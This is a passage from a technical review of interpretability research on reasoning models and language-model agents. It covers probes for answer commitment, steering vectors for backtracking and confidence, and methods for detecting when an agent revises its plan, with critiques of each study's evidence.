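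The probe is therefore better at recognising that an answer has settled than at finding the sentence where it settled. It can still shorten the reasoning. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the probe's first prediction of a final guess kept 89% of its full accuracy on MATH-500 and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens. Stopping every trace after the same fraction of its length gave worse results, so the probe isn't just detecting how far the reasoning has progressed.

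The probe may still be picking up the answer from the text, because a model that has just settled on 9 has often just written "That leaves 9". A text-only baseline would help to test this, as it would for the coding-agent probes.

Scalena and colleagues didn't test agents, and they point out that a long task may have no single final answer to commit to. An agent that has to heat an apple and put it on a table might commit to using the microwave at one step and to a particular table much later.

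### How often answers and methods really change

Reasoning models often restate an answer without changing it. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examined over 9,000 traces from three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The researchers used another language model to find each sentence in which the model proposed an answer and could plausibly have stopped. In 84% to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one answer, but it proposed that answer between five and nine times on average.

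Forced answers change more often than stated ones. In Scalena and colleagues' trace counts for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, about 41% of traces contained at least one mid-guess. Cheng and colleagues used different models and questions, but the method also matters. A model forced to answer partway through a sum may give an intermediate result. In one example from Scalena and colleagues, the Gemma model gave 21 as a forced answer while working out 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, though it may never have taken 21 to be the answer.

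Changes of method seem to be rarer still. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, collected 44,662 traces from 12 models and split them at common sentence openings, identified by the first three words of each sentence. They grouped the openings by meaning into seven types, including one they call backtracking, which contains "wait no" and "wait let me". Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read the full trace around each of 1,294 backtracking events from GPQA and judged how much the model had reconsidered.

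| What the model reconsidered | Share of events |
|---|---|
| A single calculation, fact or claim, with the method unchanged | 85.4% |
| A specific case within the problem | 12.8% |
| Its whole strategy, which it abandoned | 1.6% |

The last row represents about 21 events. It suggests that a "wait" is usually followed by a small check, like the one in sentence 5 of the invented example. The row gives a share of events, not of traces, so a trace with 20 small checks and one change of strategy would have only about 5% of its events in that row, even though the model changed strategy.

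Selecting events by their opening words could also miss changes of method, including the switch to a list in sentence 6. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this by judging 192 events of another type, which includes openings such as "alternatively perhaps". Only about three of these (1.6%) abandoned the strategy too. One model made all the judgments, which concerned multiple-choice science questions, where there may be less reason to switch methods than in a long proof.

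### Why a falling curve is a poor sign of revision

Another possible sign of a change of mind is a drop in how often forced answers match the final one. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, tested this while looking for a way to tell when a model takes its answer from a hint instead of working it out. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 50 school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer as a hint. Every 30 tokens they forced five answers and calculated

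$$c(t) = \text{share of the five answers that match the model's final answer}$$

They expected honest reasoning to contain more stretches where $c(t)$ fell as the model reconsidered, so they measured what share of the reasoning these stretches made up. This share distinguished honest from hinted reasoning with an AUC of 0.520, hardly better than guessing, and its median was zero in both conditions.

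The time when $c(t)$ first reached 0.8 was much more informative, with an AUC of 0.878. The median trace reached this level 73% of the way through its reasoning without a hint, compared with 3% with the hint.

The AUC of 0.520 measures how well backward movement detects hints, not revisions. The curve is also badly suited to detecting revisions, because it falls only if the model reaches its final answer, moves away from it and later returns. When the model in the invented example changes its answer from 10 to 9, $c(t)$ rises, because 9 is its final answer. Each point on the curve also comes from just five answers, so a single unusual answer moves that point by 0.2.

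Researchers could capture both kinds of movement by recording the most common answer at each point and counting how often it changes. They would still need many more than five samples per point to distinguish real changes from chance.

### Models that change their answer without writing

A few models reason in their hidden states and write nothing until they answer. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters. It passes its hidden state through the same four layers again and again:

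$$h_i = R(h_{i-1})$$

Huginn's developers trained it with varying numbers of repetitions, so its final layers can turn any intermediate state $h_i$ into an answer. This let Cui and Ye read the answer the model would have given at every repetition, without adding a sentence to force one.

The model answered 260 questions with four options each, in 25 different orders and over 30 repetitions. A change counted when one option led for at least three repetitions in a row, another then did the same, and the model ended on the later one. This happened in 32% of cases. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish", then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of changes, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question.

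Of the changes, 52% ended on the correct answer. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy in cases with a change than in cases without one. They don't specify whether this means 34 percentage points or a relative increase, but a rough calculation suggests a relative increase. If the cases with a change were 52% accurate, a 34-point gap would put the others at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative increase would put them at about 39%.

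Neither figure shows that changing an answer makes the model more accurate. The changes were not assigned at random, so the two groups may contain different questions. On the starfish question, the model has presumably learned the right answer, but a plausible wrong one leads at first, so the model switches to the right one. On a question about something it hasn't learned, it may settle on a wrong option immediately and keep it. What the model has learned could explain both the change and the higher accuracy.

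A fairer comparison would include only cases where the model changed its answer, and compare how often the old and new answers were correct. In Cui and Ye's breakdown, all the abandoned answers are wrong. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer, or the breakdown leaves those cases out, which would make changing answers look more useful than it is.

In a causal test, Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones, and the model's probabilities settled sooner. With plausible options, settling took 54% more repetitions on average. Plausible alternatives therefore make the model deliberate for longer, but the test doesn't show that its changes along the way are improvements.

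The 32% also can't be compared directly with the 11% to 16% of written traces in which Cheng and colleagues' models proposed more than one answer. A written trace contains only the answers the model states, whereas Cui and Ye counted every option that led for three repetitions. Both figures concern answers, so neither shows whether the model changed its method.

### Directions that cause backtracking

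Researchers have also used steering to find out what makes a model backtrack. They usually compute the steering vector as a difference between average hidden states:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{h\in D_+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{h\in D} h$$

The set $D_+$ contains hidden states from places where the model backtracks, and $D$ contains hidden states from all the reasoning. Subtracting the average of $D$ from the average of $D_+$ removes what the two sets share, such as general features of reasoning text, and leaves what is distinctive about backtracking.

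Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied this to three distilled models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. GPT-4o labelled passages as backtracking if the model abandoned its current approach and tried another. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. But the researchers had taken many of the hidden states from the backtracking passages themselves, so the vector could partly represent words such as "wait" instead of whatever led the model to write them.

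Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base model it was trained from. They ran both models on the same reasoning and calculated a vector from each model's hidden states. They took these states from about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence.

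The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, and the two vectors were similar (cosine of about 0.74). Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that the reasoning model learned to respond to it by backtracking when it was trained on R1's reasoning.

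It isn't clear what the vector represents. It doesn't directly raise the scores of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract than a word. However, it is active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several signals that work together. Adding random noise to the activations also made the model write "wait" more often, though adding the vector had a much larger effect.

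They measured backtracking as the share of words in the reasoning that were "wait" or "hmm". They checked this measure against labels from GPT-4o and people and found it acceptable for their purposes. But ReasonOps suggests that a model can write many such words without changing its method.

A later paper by Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), examined how much of a reasoning model's behaviour its base model can already produce. In each of nine pairs of base and reasoning models, the base model wrote the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the reasoning model's hidden state to choose one of 5 to 15 types of reasoning behaviour, then steered the base model with a vector for that type.

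They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model steering closed. For example, if a base model solves 40% of problems and the reasoning model solves 80%, a steered base model that solves 70% has closed three-quarters of the gap. Steering closed about 76% of the gap on average for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but 11% for distilled models. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation gives it new ones.

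This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that the vector from a distilled model doesn't make its base model backtrack. But the figure for distilled models may also be low because one vector per behaviour was too simple to reproduce what those models had learned. The experiment steered many behaviours together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from backtracking.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

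If a model backtracks when it is unsure, changing its confidence should change how often it backtracks. Cheng and colleagues tested this at the points where their models proposed an answer. They added a sentence asking for the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 9 and read its reply from the probabilities of the digits. They then computed two vectors:

- The **confidence direction** is the average hidden state just before a high-confidence reply minus the average just before a low-confidence reply.
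- The **commitment direction** is the average hidden state at the last answer proposal in a trace minus the average at earlier proposals.

The measure of backtracking was the probability that the next token would be a word such as "wait" or "but". Such a word immediately followed at least half of the earlier proposals, but no more than about 2% of the last ones.

For each direction, the table shows the difference between adding the vector and subtracting it. The first two columns of results give the change in the probability of a backtracking word, in percentage points. The last two give the change in stated confidence, in points on the 0-to-9 scale.

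| Model | Backtracking, confidence direction | Backtracking, commitment direction | Stated confidence, confidence direction | Stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 | 55.6 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.5 | 64.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 74.4 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction affected backtracking about as strongly as the commitment direction did, even though the researchers derived it from answers to a question about confidence. But the commitment direction had little effect on stated confidence. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.028.

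One explanation is that confidence influences the decision to backtrack, while the commitment direction acts closer to the output. Cheng and colleagues converted both directions into token scores. One end of the commitment direction favoured words such as "But" and "However", and in Olmo the other end favoured the start of the marker that ends the reasoning. Pushing the model towards these tokens would change whether it stops reasoning without changing how confident it is. The confidence direction favoured words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other.

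The effect also lasts beyond the next word. When the researchers kept steering towards high confidence after an early proposal, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average and proposed an answer 4.18 fewer times. Steering towards low confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy changed little in either case.

Steering towards high confidence from the start shortened the reasoning by 8.4% to 20.0%, but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Starting the steering only after the model had written 5,000 tokens recovered some or all of this loss but saved fewer tokens. The researchers suggest that early confidence can make a model skip checks it needs.

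The models may rely less on this confidence direction when nobody is steering them. In Olmo and Qwen, hidden states further along the direction were more likely to come from a model's last proposal, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. The distilled model showed no such correlation, although steering worked there too. The models also sometimes stopped without expressing confidence, writing that they had spent enough time and would go with their current answer.

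### Whether to reconsider and what to try next

These directions control whether a model keeps reconsidering, and for how long. The experiments don't show that the directions determine which method it tries next, because the researchers measured words of doubt, the amount of labelled backtracking, the number of answer proposals or the length of the reasoning, none of which identifies the method. In Cheng and colleagues' traces, additional proposals usually repeated the same answer.

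The vectors are also unlikely to contain a particular strategy, because researchers compute each one by averaging over many unrelated problems, and anything specific to one problem mostly cancels out. Researchers would add the same vector whether the model was counting multiples or balancing a chemical equation. The vector might make the model more likely to abandon its approach, but the idea of listing the numbers instead would have to come from the rest of the model's computation.

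In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that changing the first word distilled R1 models wrote could change their general reasoning style. Starting with "Okay" consistently led to long reasoning with frequent checks, whereas "To" tended to produce a direct solution. Starting with "Okay" improved performance by up to 60% on sums in an unfamiliar number base, but the models did better with "To" on simple questions about capital cities.

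In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems, with half the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. Models trained with only one type of solution for each problem became increasingly certain about which type to use, while the choices of models trained with both types for each problem stayed more balanced. The researchers argue that the more certain models had learned to choose based on superficial features of the question, because the training examples included no explanation of why one type was better.

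These experiments concern a choice at the start, not a switch between methods halfway through. To test switching, researchers could use problems that two methods can solve. They would let the model begin with one method, steer it towards low confidence at the same sentence in every run, and record which method it used afterwards. They could then keep the confidence steering the same and add a second vector, computed from runs that used the other method. If the confidence vector changed how often the model abandoned its method and the second vector changed which method it moved to, the two decisions would depend on at least partly separate information.

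## Detecting when an agent changes its plan after new information

An agent's remaining plan changes at every step because completed actions are no longer part of it. To detect revision, researchers have to separate this ordinary progress from a change to the plan itself. They also have to account for observations, which a model reasoning by itself doesn't receive. Each observation adds text to the agent's context, and that text alters the activations whether or not the agent changes its plan.

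### Comparing what remains with what should remain

Suppose the apple agent is holding the cold apple, and a perfect decoder could list everything it plans to do from step $t$ onwards:

$$R_t = (\text{go to microwave},\ \text{heat apple there},\ \text{go to side table},\ \text{put apple down})$$

The agent walks to the microwave and looks inside. Its remaining plan could then take one of three forms.

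| What happens | Remaining plan $R_{t+1}$ | Difference from the old plan |
|---|---|---|
| The microwave is free | Heat apple there, go to side table, put apple down | Only the completed action is gone |
| A bowl is inside, and the agent clears it out | Take out bowl, heat apple there, go to side table, put apple down | One action is new |
| A bowl is inside, and the agent chooses the stove | Go to stove, heat apple there, go to side table, put apple down | The microwave has been replaced |

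A detector that compares $R_{t+1}$ with $R_t$ registers a change in every row. It should instead compare $R_{t+1}$ with the old plan minus its first action. In the first row, these match exactly. In the second, all the old actions remain in their original order, so the agent has repaired the plan without replacing it. The third row is the only one where a planned action disappears before the agent has carried it out.

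Real decoders make mistakes that can look like revisions. Suppose a decoder identifies each planned action correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, and reads the same three remaining actions before and after an observation. The chance that all six readings are right is $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, so the decoded plan would seem to change in nearly half of the cases where the real one stayed the same. The maze decoder of Arghal and colleagues was much less accurate than this, even for the next move.

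A bowl in the microwave is also unusual, so a probe could detect the surprise rather than the decision that follows. A useful control would be an equally odd observation that leaves the plan intact, such as a bowl on top of the microwave. The probe would also need to be tested before the agent writes "I'll use the stove", since after that anyone can detect the revision by reading the text.

### Which tool calls depend on which

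Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, decoded the dependencies between an agent's tool calls, which are structured requests to outside programs. For example, one call might find a customer's ID, and a later call might use that ID to look up an order. These dependencies are simpler than the agent's whole remaining plan, which no published decoder recovers. The study used Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves customers of a simulated shop.

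Sun and Kazakov drew an edge from call $i$ to call $j$ if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments. The 105 trajectories contained 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 of them with an edge. They trained a linear probe to predict whether a pair had an edge, using the hidden states just after the two calls, averaged over seven layers. They tested the probe only on trajectories that were not in its training data.

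| Information available to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Positions of the two calls and length of the run | 0.792 |
| Positions and tool names | 0.823 |
| Positions, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Hidden states at both calls | 0.869 |

Position does well because customer service follows a routine in which the agent finds the customer, then the order, and then changes or cancels it. The hidden states add a modest but reliable 0.077. The text baseline is weaker than it could be, because shared characters define the edges and a program that searched for them would recover every edge. The result therefore shows that the model represents these dependencies, but not that it represents anything a reader couldn't find in the transcript.

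A stricter definition, which counted only matching identifiers such as customer numbers, made the hidden states look better. The score from position fell to 0.658 and the probe reached 0.947. (The paper counts 414 edges under the original definition in this check, not 286, over the same 1,129 pairs, so the two sets of results may not be fully comparable.)

The hidden states were most useful when the agent saw the result of each call before making the next. On TaskBench, where a model writes all its calls at once, adding hidden states to position did not help the probe identify indirect dependencies (those that run through another call).

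### An empty response and a swapped identifier

To find out what the probe responds to, Sun and Kazakov altered one tool response midway through each run and let the agent continue. In one version, they replaced the response with an empty result. In the other, they swapped one identifier for another, which changes a value but not the kind of information the call returns.

The empty response changed the decoded graph in 53% of the runs, with an effect size of 0.87. (Effect size here is the average difference divided by how much the differences vary. By convention, 0.8 is large.) The swapped identifier had an effect size of only 0.06. Sun and Kazakov conclude that the probe tracks the structure of the dependencies, not the values passed between calls.

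However, the 0.87 comes from comparing the decoded graphs in the original and altered runs with each other, while the 0.06 comes from comparing how far each graph was from a reference solution to the task. On the second measure, the empty response scored 0.00, lower than the swapped identifier. The first measure counts edges that differ, so it can't fall below zero, and any variation between the runs raises it. Only 32 of the 120 swaps affected a value that a later call in the reference solution would have used.

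A second experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers replayed 185 recorded runs on another benchmark, ComplexFuncBench, with the later calls held fixed, much as in replay pairing. The effect sizes were 0.70 for an emptied response and 0.02 for a swapped value. This is good evidence that the probe reacts more strongly to missing information than to a changed value.

This is weaker evidence that the probe detects a revised plan. In the replay, the later calls were identical with and without the empty response, so the change in the decoded graph couldn't reflect a change in what the agent did. The model might have formed a new plan that the recorded text kept it from following. A simpler explanation is that the probe merely recognises an empty response and correctly removes the edge, since an empty response can't supply an argument to any later call.

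In the shop runs, by contrast, the agent could adapt, and often made different calls after the empty response. But the probe reads both calls at their own positions, so it can detect whether call 3 feeds call 7 only after the agent has written call 7. In the kitchen, this would mean detecting the switch to the stove after the agent has turned the stove on. A probe that read only the earlier call would be closer to a forecast, but limiting the probe to one of the two calls, or to a single layer, lowered its AUC by 0.03 to 0.08, which at worst makes it no better than position.

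The decoded edges also don't form a coherent plan. When the probe predicted that call 1 feeds call 2 and call 2 feeds call 3, it also predicted an edge from call 1 to call 3 in only 31% of cases, compared with 43% expected if its edge predictions were independent. This isn't a contradiction, because two direct edges don't have to imply a third, but the "graph" is a collection of separate predictions.

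### A changed reading with the same next action

Sun and Kazakov also tested whether the decoded information affects behaviour. They found 80 pairs of trajectories that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one edge. They copied the hidden state at the earlier call from one trajectory into the other, let the change spread through the network, and applied the probe at the later, unpatched call.

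At layer 57 of 64, the patch moved the probe's reading towards the other trajectory in 87.5% of pairs. The average movement was only 0.008. At layer 41, the reading moved slightly in the wrong direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, patches at two of the later layers also moved the reading in the expected direction, and a patch at an earlier layer moved it the other way. No patch in either model changed which tool the agent called next.

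The information does seem to travel from one call to another, at least from some layers, but these results don't show that the agent uses it to choose. Sun and Kazakov limit their claims to representation. One possible reason for the lack of effect is that the identifiers and earlier calls were still in the context, where the model could read them even after the patch changed one hidden state.

The probe was also of little use for early warnings. When the researchers used it after two calls to predict whether the run would fail, its AUC was 0.616, compared with 0.653 for position alone.

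### Labelling steps as succeeding or failing

*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem in terms of success. It describes an agent that had to put a roll of paper next to a toilet. The agent began sensibly by searching the shelves, but then tried to take the roll from a drawer that didn't exist. The final score shows that this run failed, but not where it began to go wrong.

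To score individual steps, they let the agent finish the task $N$ times from the same point and averaged the results:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(\tau_t, e^{(i)})$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the trajectory so far, $e^{(i)}$ is one sampled continuation, and $r$ is the final reward. If the apple agent succeeds in seven of ten continuations, the step gets a score of 0.7.

Kaur and colleagues then used conformal prediction, a method for comparing a new case with known examples, to decide which scores count as success. For example, suppose there are 99 successful steps and 99 failing ones. If 30 of the successful steps scored 0.7 or lower, a new step with a score of 0.7 gets a success value of $p_s = (30+1)/(99+1) = 0.31$. If only four of the failing steps scored 0.7 or higher, its failure value is $p_f = (4+1)/(99+1) = 0.05$. At the paper's threshold of 0.1, this score is ordinary for a success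 but unusual for a failure, so the step gets the label "success". If the values are reversed, it gets the opposite label. When new steps resemble the known examples, the method labels at most 10% of successful steps as failing and at most 10% of failing steps as successful.

A step that could plausibly belong to either group gets no label. This makes the labels more reliable, but the probes then learn from the clearer cases. Any test that uses the same labels will also be easier than real monitoring, which has to handle the ambiguous steps too.

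The agent was Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on expert runs. Kaur and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each step and layer. The probes' accuracy ranged from 60% to 95% on ALFWorld. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, it ranged from 83% to 100% on familiar kinds of task and from 50% to 100% on new ones. The test sets seem to have been small, since every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit about 20 cases per step.

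The probe's accuracy on ALFWorld was highest, at 95%, on the second step, before the agent had done much that could succeed or fail. As with the coding agents, the probe may only be detecting which tasks are hard.

In a small test, Kaur and colleagues steered the agent's activations once, at the third step, towards those of successful runs. This raised accuracy on ScienceWorld by 1.1%. In one example, the steered agent followed the instructions for measuring a temperature in the right order, while the unsteered agent got stuck in a loop because it acted as if it were already holding the thermometer. The gain from steering was the smallest of the four they list. Choosing the best of several samples gained 2.8%, and two forms of further training gained 4.2% and 6.8%. They describe the steering results as preliminary and the gain as competitive with methods that need more computation.

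Even a perfect success probe would not detect when an agent revises its plan. If the apple agent finds the bowl and immediately goes to a working stove, its chance of success may hardly change even though it has a new plan. If it keeps trying to put the apple in the full microwave, its chance of success falls even though its plan is the same. A sudden drop can indicate that the agent needs to revise its plan, but to find out whether it has done so, we have to look at what it intends to do next.

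### When a layer opposes the residual stream

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, looked for signs that a network processes later steps differently from early ones, rather than training probes for particular plans. They compared Qwen3-30B, GLM-4.5-Air and MiniMax-M2, using trajectories from research, programming and work with tables.

For each layer, they measured the angle between what the layer adds and what is already in the residual stream:

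$$S(l) = \cos(u_l, h_l)$$

The vector $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $u_l$ is everything the layer adds to it. Cui and Luo call a positive value "amplification", because the layer strengthens the existing direction, and a negative value "correction", because the layer opposes it. A value near zero means that the layer adds something new. In Qwen3's first step the values were mostly smooth and positive, but by the fifth they switched between positive and negative much more often, especially in the middle and deep layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the model repeatedly revises its internal state as the task goes on.

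The word "correction" suggests more than the measure can show. Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers. The first represents something general about the text, and the second represents the choice of appliance, positive for the microwave and negative for the stove. The stream starts at $(4, 1)$, so the model slightly favours the microwave.

| Layer adds | Cosine | New state | Appliance |
|---|---|---|---|
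| $(-1, 2)$ | −0.22 | $(3, 3)$ | Microwave, more strongly than before |
| $(1, -2)$ | +0.22 | $(5, -1)$ | Stove |

The first update strengthens the old plan but counts as a correction, and the second replaces the plan but counts as amplification. The labels are wrong because the cosine depends on the whole vector. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the part that concerns the plan may contribute very little to the cosine.

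The measure also compares each layer with the previous ones while the model processes the same text, rather than comparing the plan at one step with the plan at the next. A layer could oppose the stream because an earlier layer produced a poor first estimate of the current token, even in a task where the agent never changes its plan. In Qwen3, the measure's final lasting switch from negative to positive came about 40% of the way through the network in all three kinds of task, so some opposition between layers is part of the model's normal processing.

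Cui and Luo also skipped individual layers and measured how much this changed the later ones:

$$E(s,l) = \max_p \frac{\lVert C_l - \tilde C_l\rVert}{\lVert C_l\rVert}$$

Here $C_l$ is what layer $l$ normally contributes, and $\tilde C_l$ is what it contributes when the model skips the earlier layer $s$ from position $p$ onwards. In the first step, skipping a layer mostly affected its neighbours. By the fourth step, the effects reached much further through the network. The paper concludes that the agent uses more of its depth as its reasoning becomes more complex.

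Context length could explain much of both results. At every step the model reads the whole history so far, and Cui and Luo report no comparison with an equally long text that requires no planning. Length also directly affects the second measure, which is the largest value over all positions. If the researchers searched every position, a longer text would give them more chances to find a large value, even if the typical effect stayed the same.

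One of the researchers' own checks also counts against an explanation in terms of the agent's plans. They had Qwen3 process trajectories that MiniMax had produced. The effects of skipping layers spread through the network in the same way, although Qwen3 had chosen none of the actions and had no plan of its own to revise. The researchers cite this as evidence that the pattern comes from the task and not from a model's writing style, but the result would also fit a model simply reading a longer and more varied document.

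A fairer comparison would hold the length fixed and vary only whether the plan has to change. For example, the same run could end with a sentence in which the microwave is free or one of equal length in which it is occupied. If the layers opposed the residual stream more often only when the agent then went to the stove, the pattern would be related to revision. The directions that make reasoning models backtrack would need the same test, since they mostly affect whether a model expresses doubt.

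### Extending a plan and replacing it

To judge a detector, researchers need runs in which they know when the agent revised its plan. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides useful cases. Its main test is a game with nine rooms and a coin. The agent knows which room contains the coin but not how the rooms connect, which it learns only by moving around.

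The study compared two ways of planning in a game where an agent searches rooms for a coin. An aggressive agent guesses the connections between rooms that it hasn't seen, writes a complete route to the coin, and writes another only when the game rejects a move. A conservative agent relies on what it has seen, so it plans as far as an unexplored room, looks around, and then plans the next part. Both kinds of agent nearly always found the coin when the language model wrote the route itself. The table gives averages per game.

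| Model | Aggressive, rejected plans | Aggressive, model calls | Conservative, rejected plans | Conservative, model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 3.10 | 4.09 | 0.03 | 4.23 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2.69 | 3.68 | 0.09 | 4.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.61 | 3.61 | 0.00 | 4.45 |

The two agents write new plans about equally often, but for different reasons. The aggressive agent nearly always writes one to replace a plan that failed, while the conservative agent almost always writes one to add the next part to a plan that worked. A detector that counted new plans, or large changes in the activations when the model writes one, could give both agents the same score. These runs would therefore make a good test set for checking whether a detector can tell revisions from extensions.

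They also show that new information can contradict a plan before the agent responds to it. The game carries out a planned route until the route ends or a move fails. In 20% of the aggressive agents' planning rounds, a move in the planned direction led to a different room from the one named in the plan. The plan was wrong from then on, but the agent usually found out only when a later move failed. Researchers labeling the data have to decide whether the change begins when the contradicting information appears, when the model first reads it, or when the model writes a new route.

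Sometimes the model reads the information and doesn't use it. In another version of the experiment, the language model described the rooms in a formal planning language and a separate program calculated the route. The aggressive version of this system failed about three times per game. Most failures came from the model's wrong guesses about connections it hadn't yet seen, but in between 0.47 and 0.67 failures per game, the model contradicted a connection it had already been told about or observed.

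Huang and colleagues also gave the aggressive agents statistics about the layout, for example that one room is east of another in 86% of games. This roughly halved the number of rejected plans for DeepSeek-Flash when it wrote its own routes. But when Gemini-3-Flash wrote the formal descriptions, contradictions with known facts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 per game. In some cases, Gemini-3-Flash put back a likely connection after seeing that it wasn't there. These cases are as useful to a detector as the revisions, because the agent had good reason to change its plan and didn't.

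Such errors don't always come from an outdated plan. The conservative DeepSeek-Flash system averaged 1.59 failures per game in the formal version, and 1.52 of those involved a wrong location for the agent itself, usually because the system had copied the starting room instead of updating it. The route may have been sensible from that room, so an observer who sees only the mistake may not be able to tell whether the agent's plan or its recorded location was outdated.

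### Why a rewritten plan may be the same plan

Some systems write a new plan at every step, whether or not they need one. *ReHoPER* (Ahmadnia and Caragea, 2026) uses this method to answer difficult questions. The model lists several smaller questions that would help, answers the first, discards the rest, and writes a new list that takes the answer into account. It repeats this up to ten times along each of six separate paths, and the answer with the most votes becomes the final answer.

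Ahmadnia and Caragea report that rewriting the list often changes the original sequence of questions. This alone doesn't show that the answers caused the changes. The model samples its text at random, so it could produce a different list from exactly the same history. A new list may also ask the same thing in other words. To measure the effect of new information, one would write the next list several times before and after each answer, and then compare

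$$\Delta = P(\text{next question differs} \mid \text{new answer}) - P(\text{next question differs} \mid \text{same history})$$

Both rates should count a paraphrase as the same question. As a made-up example, if the next question changed in 60% of cases after a new answer and in 45% when the model simply tried again, only 15 percentage points would be due to the answer.

The researchers compared the full method with two simpler ones. The first writes a single list and works through it without replanning. The second writes only the next question at each step. Under the prompt that worked best overall, the full method answered 66.7% of questions correctly on average, compared with 62.9% without replanning and 64.2% without a list. The differences were similar under the other two prompts.

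This could mean that the model benefits from adapting its plan, but the full method also asks more questions. On one dataset of problems that require several facts, it asked 7.2 questions per path, while the version without replanning asked 3.0 before its list ran out. Much of the replanning must therefore have extended the list. Each question also gives the method another answer to include in the vote, so part of the gain may come from extra votes.

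The largest gains came on a puzzle where replanning should matter least. The model had to take the second-to-last letter of each of four words and join the letters. The right sequence of smaller questions is clear from the start, and learning the letter from the first word gives no reason to treat the second word differently. Yet the full method beat the better of the two simpler versions by 3.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Rewriting the list of questions may have let the model fix a poor first plan or add missing questions. It is less likely to have helped the model adjust a good plan to new information.

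### When a change of plan is worth its cost

An agent that meets an obstacle can repair its plan, replace it or give up, and the best choice depends on more than the obstacle. Huang and colleagues recommend bold planning when failed actions have minor consequences and good background knowledge is available, and cautious planning when failures have serious consequences. A simple calculation, not taken from their paper, shows the same kind of trade-off for the apple agent.

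Suppose finishing the task earns $V$ points and every step costs one point. Repairing the plan takes $c_r$ steps and succeeds with probability $p_r$. Replacing it takes $c_n$ steps and succeeds with probability $p_n$. Replacing is better than repairing if

$$(p_n - p_r)\,V > c_n - c_r$$

and the agent should give up if neither option is worth its cost, so that $p_rV < c_r$ and $p_nV < c_n$.

Suppose the agent needs six steps to clear the microwave and finish the task, with an 85% chance of success. Using the stove takes eight steps because it is further away, but succeeds 95% of the time. If $V$ is the value of finishing the task, measured in steps, the stove is the better choice when $0.10\,V > 2$, or $V > 20$.

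| Value of finishing | Clear the microwave | Use the stove | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | −1.75 | −3.25 | Give up |
| 10 points | 2.5 | 1.5 | Repair the plan |
| 40 points | 28 | 30 | Replace the plan |

The agent sees the same bowl in the same microwave in every row, which suggests a way to distinguish a probe that tracks revision from one that reacts only to surprise. Researchers could state the value of the task at the start, keep every later observation identical, and read the activations just after the agent learns about the bowl. The surprise probe would give the same reading each time, while the revision probe's reading should change at the value where the agent itself begins to prefer the stove. That value may not be 20, since language models don't necessarily weigh costs this way. The revision probe should also predict the agent's choices better than a simple rule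 based on the stated value.

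## Causes of planning failure in long tasks

Language model agents fail more often as tasks get longer, but the length they can manage has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks that length with the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

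Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

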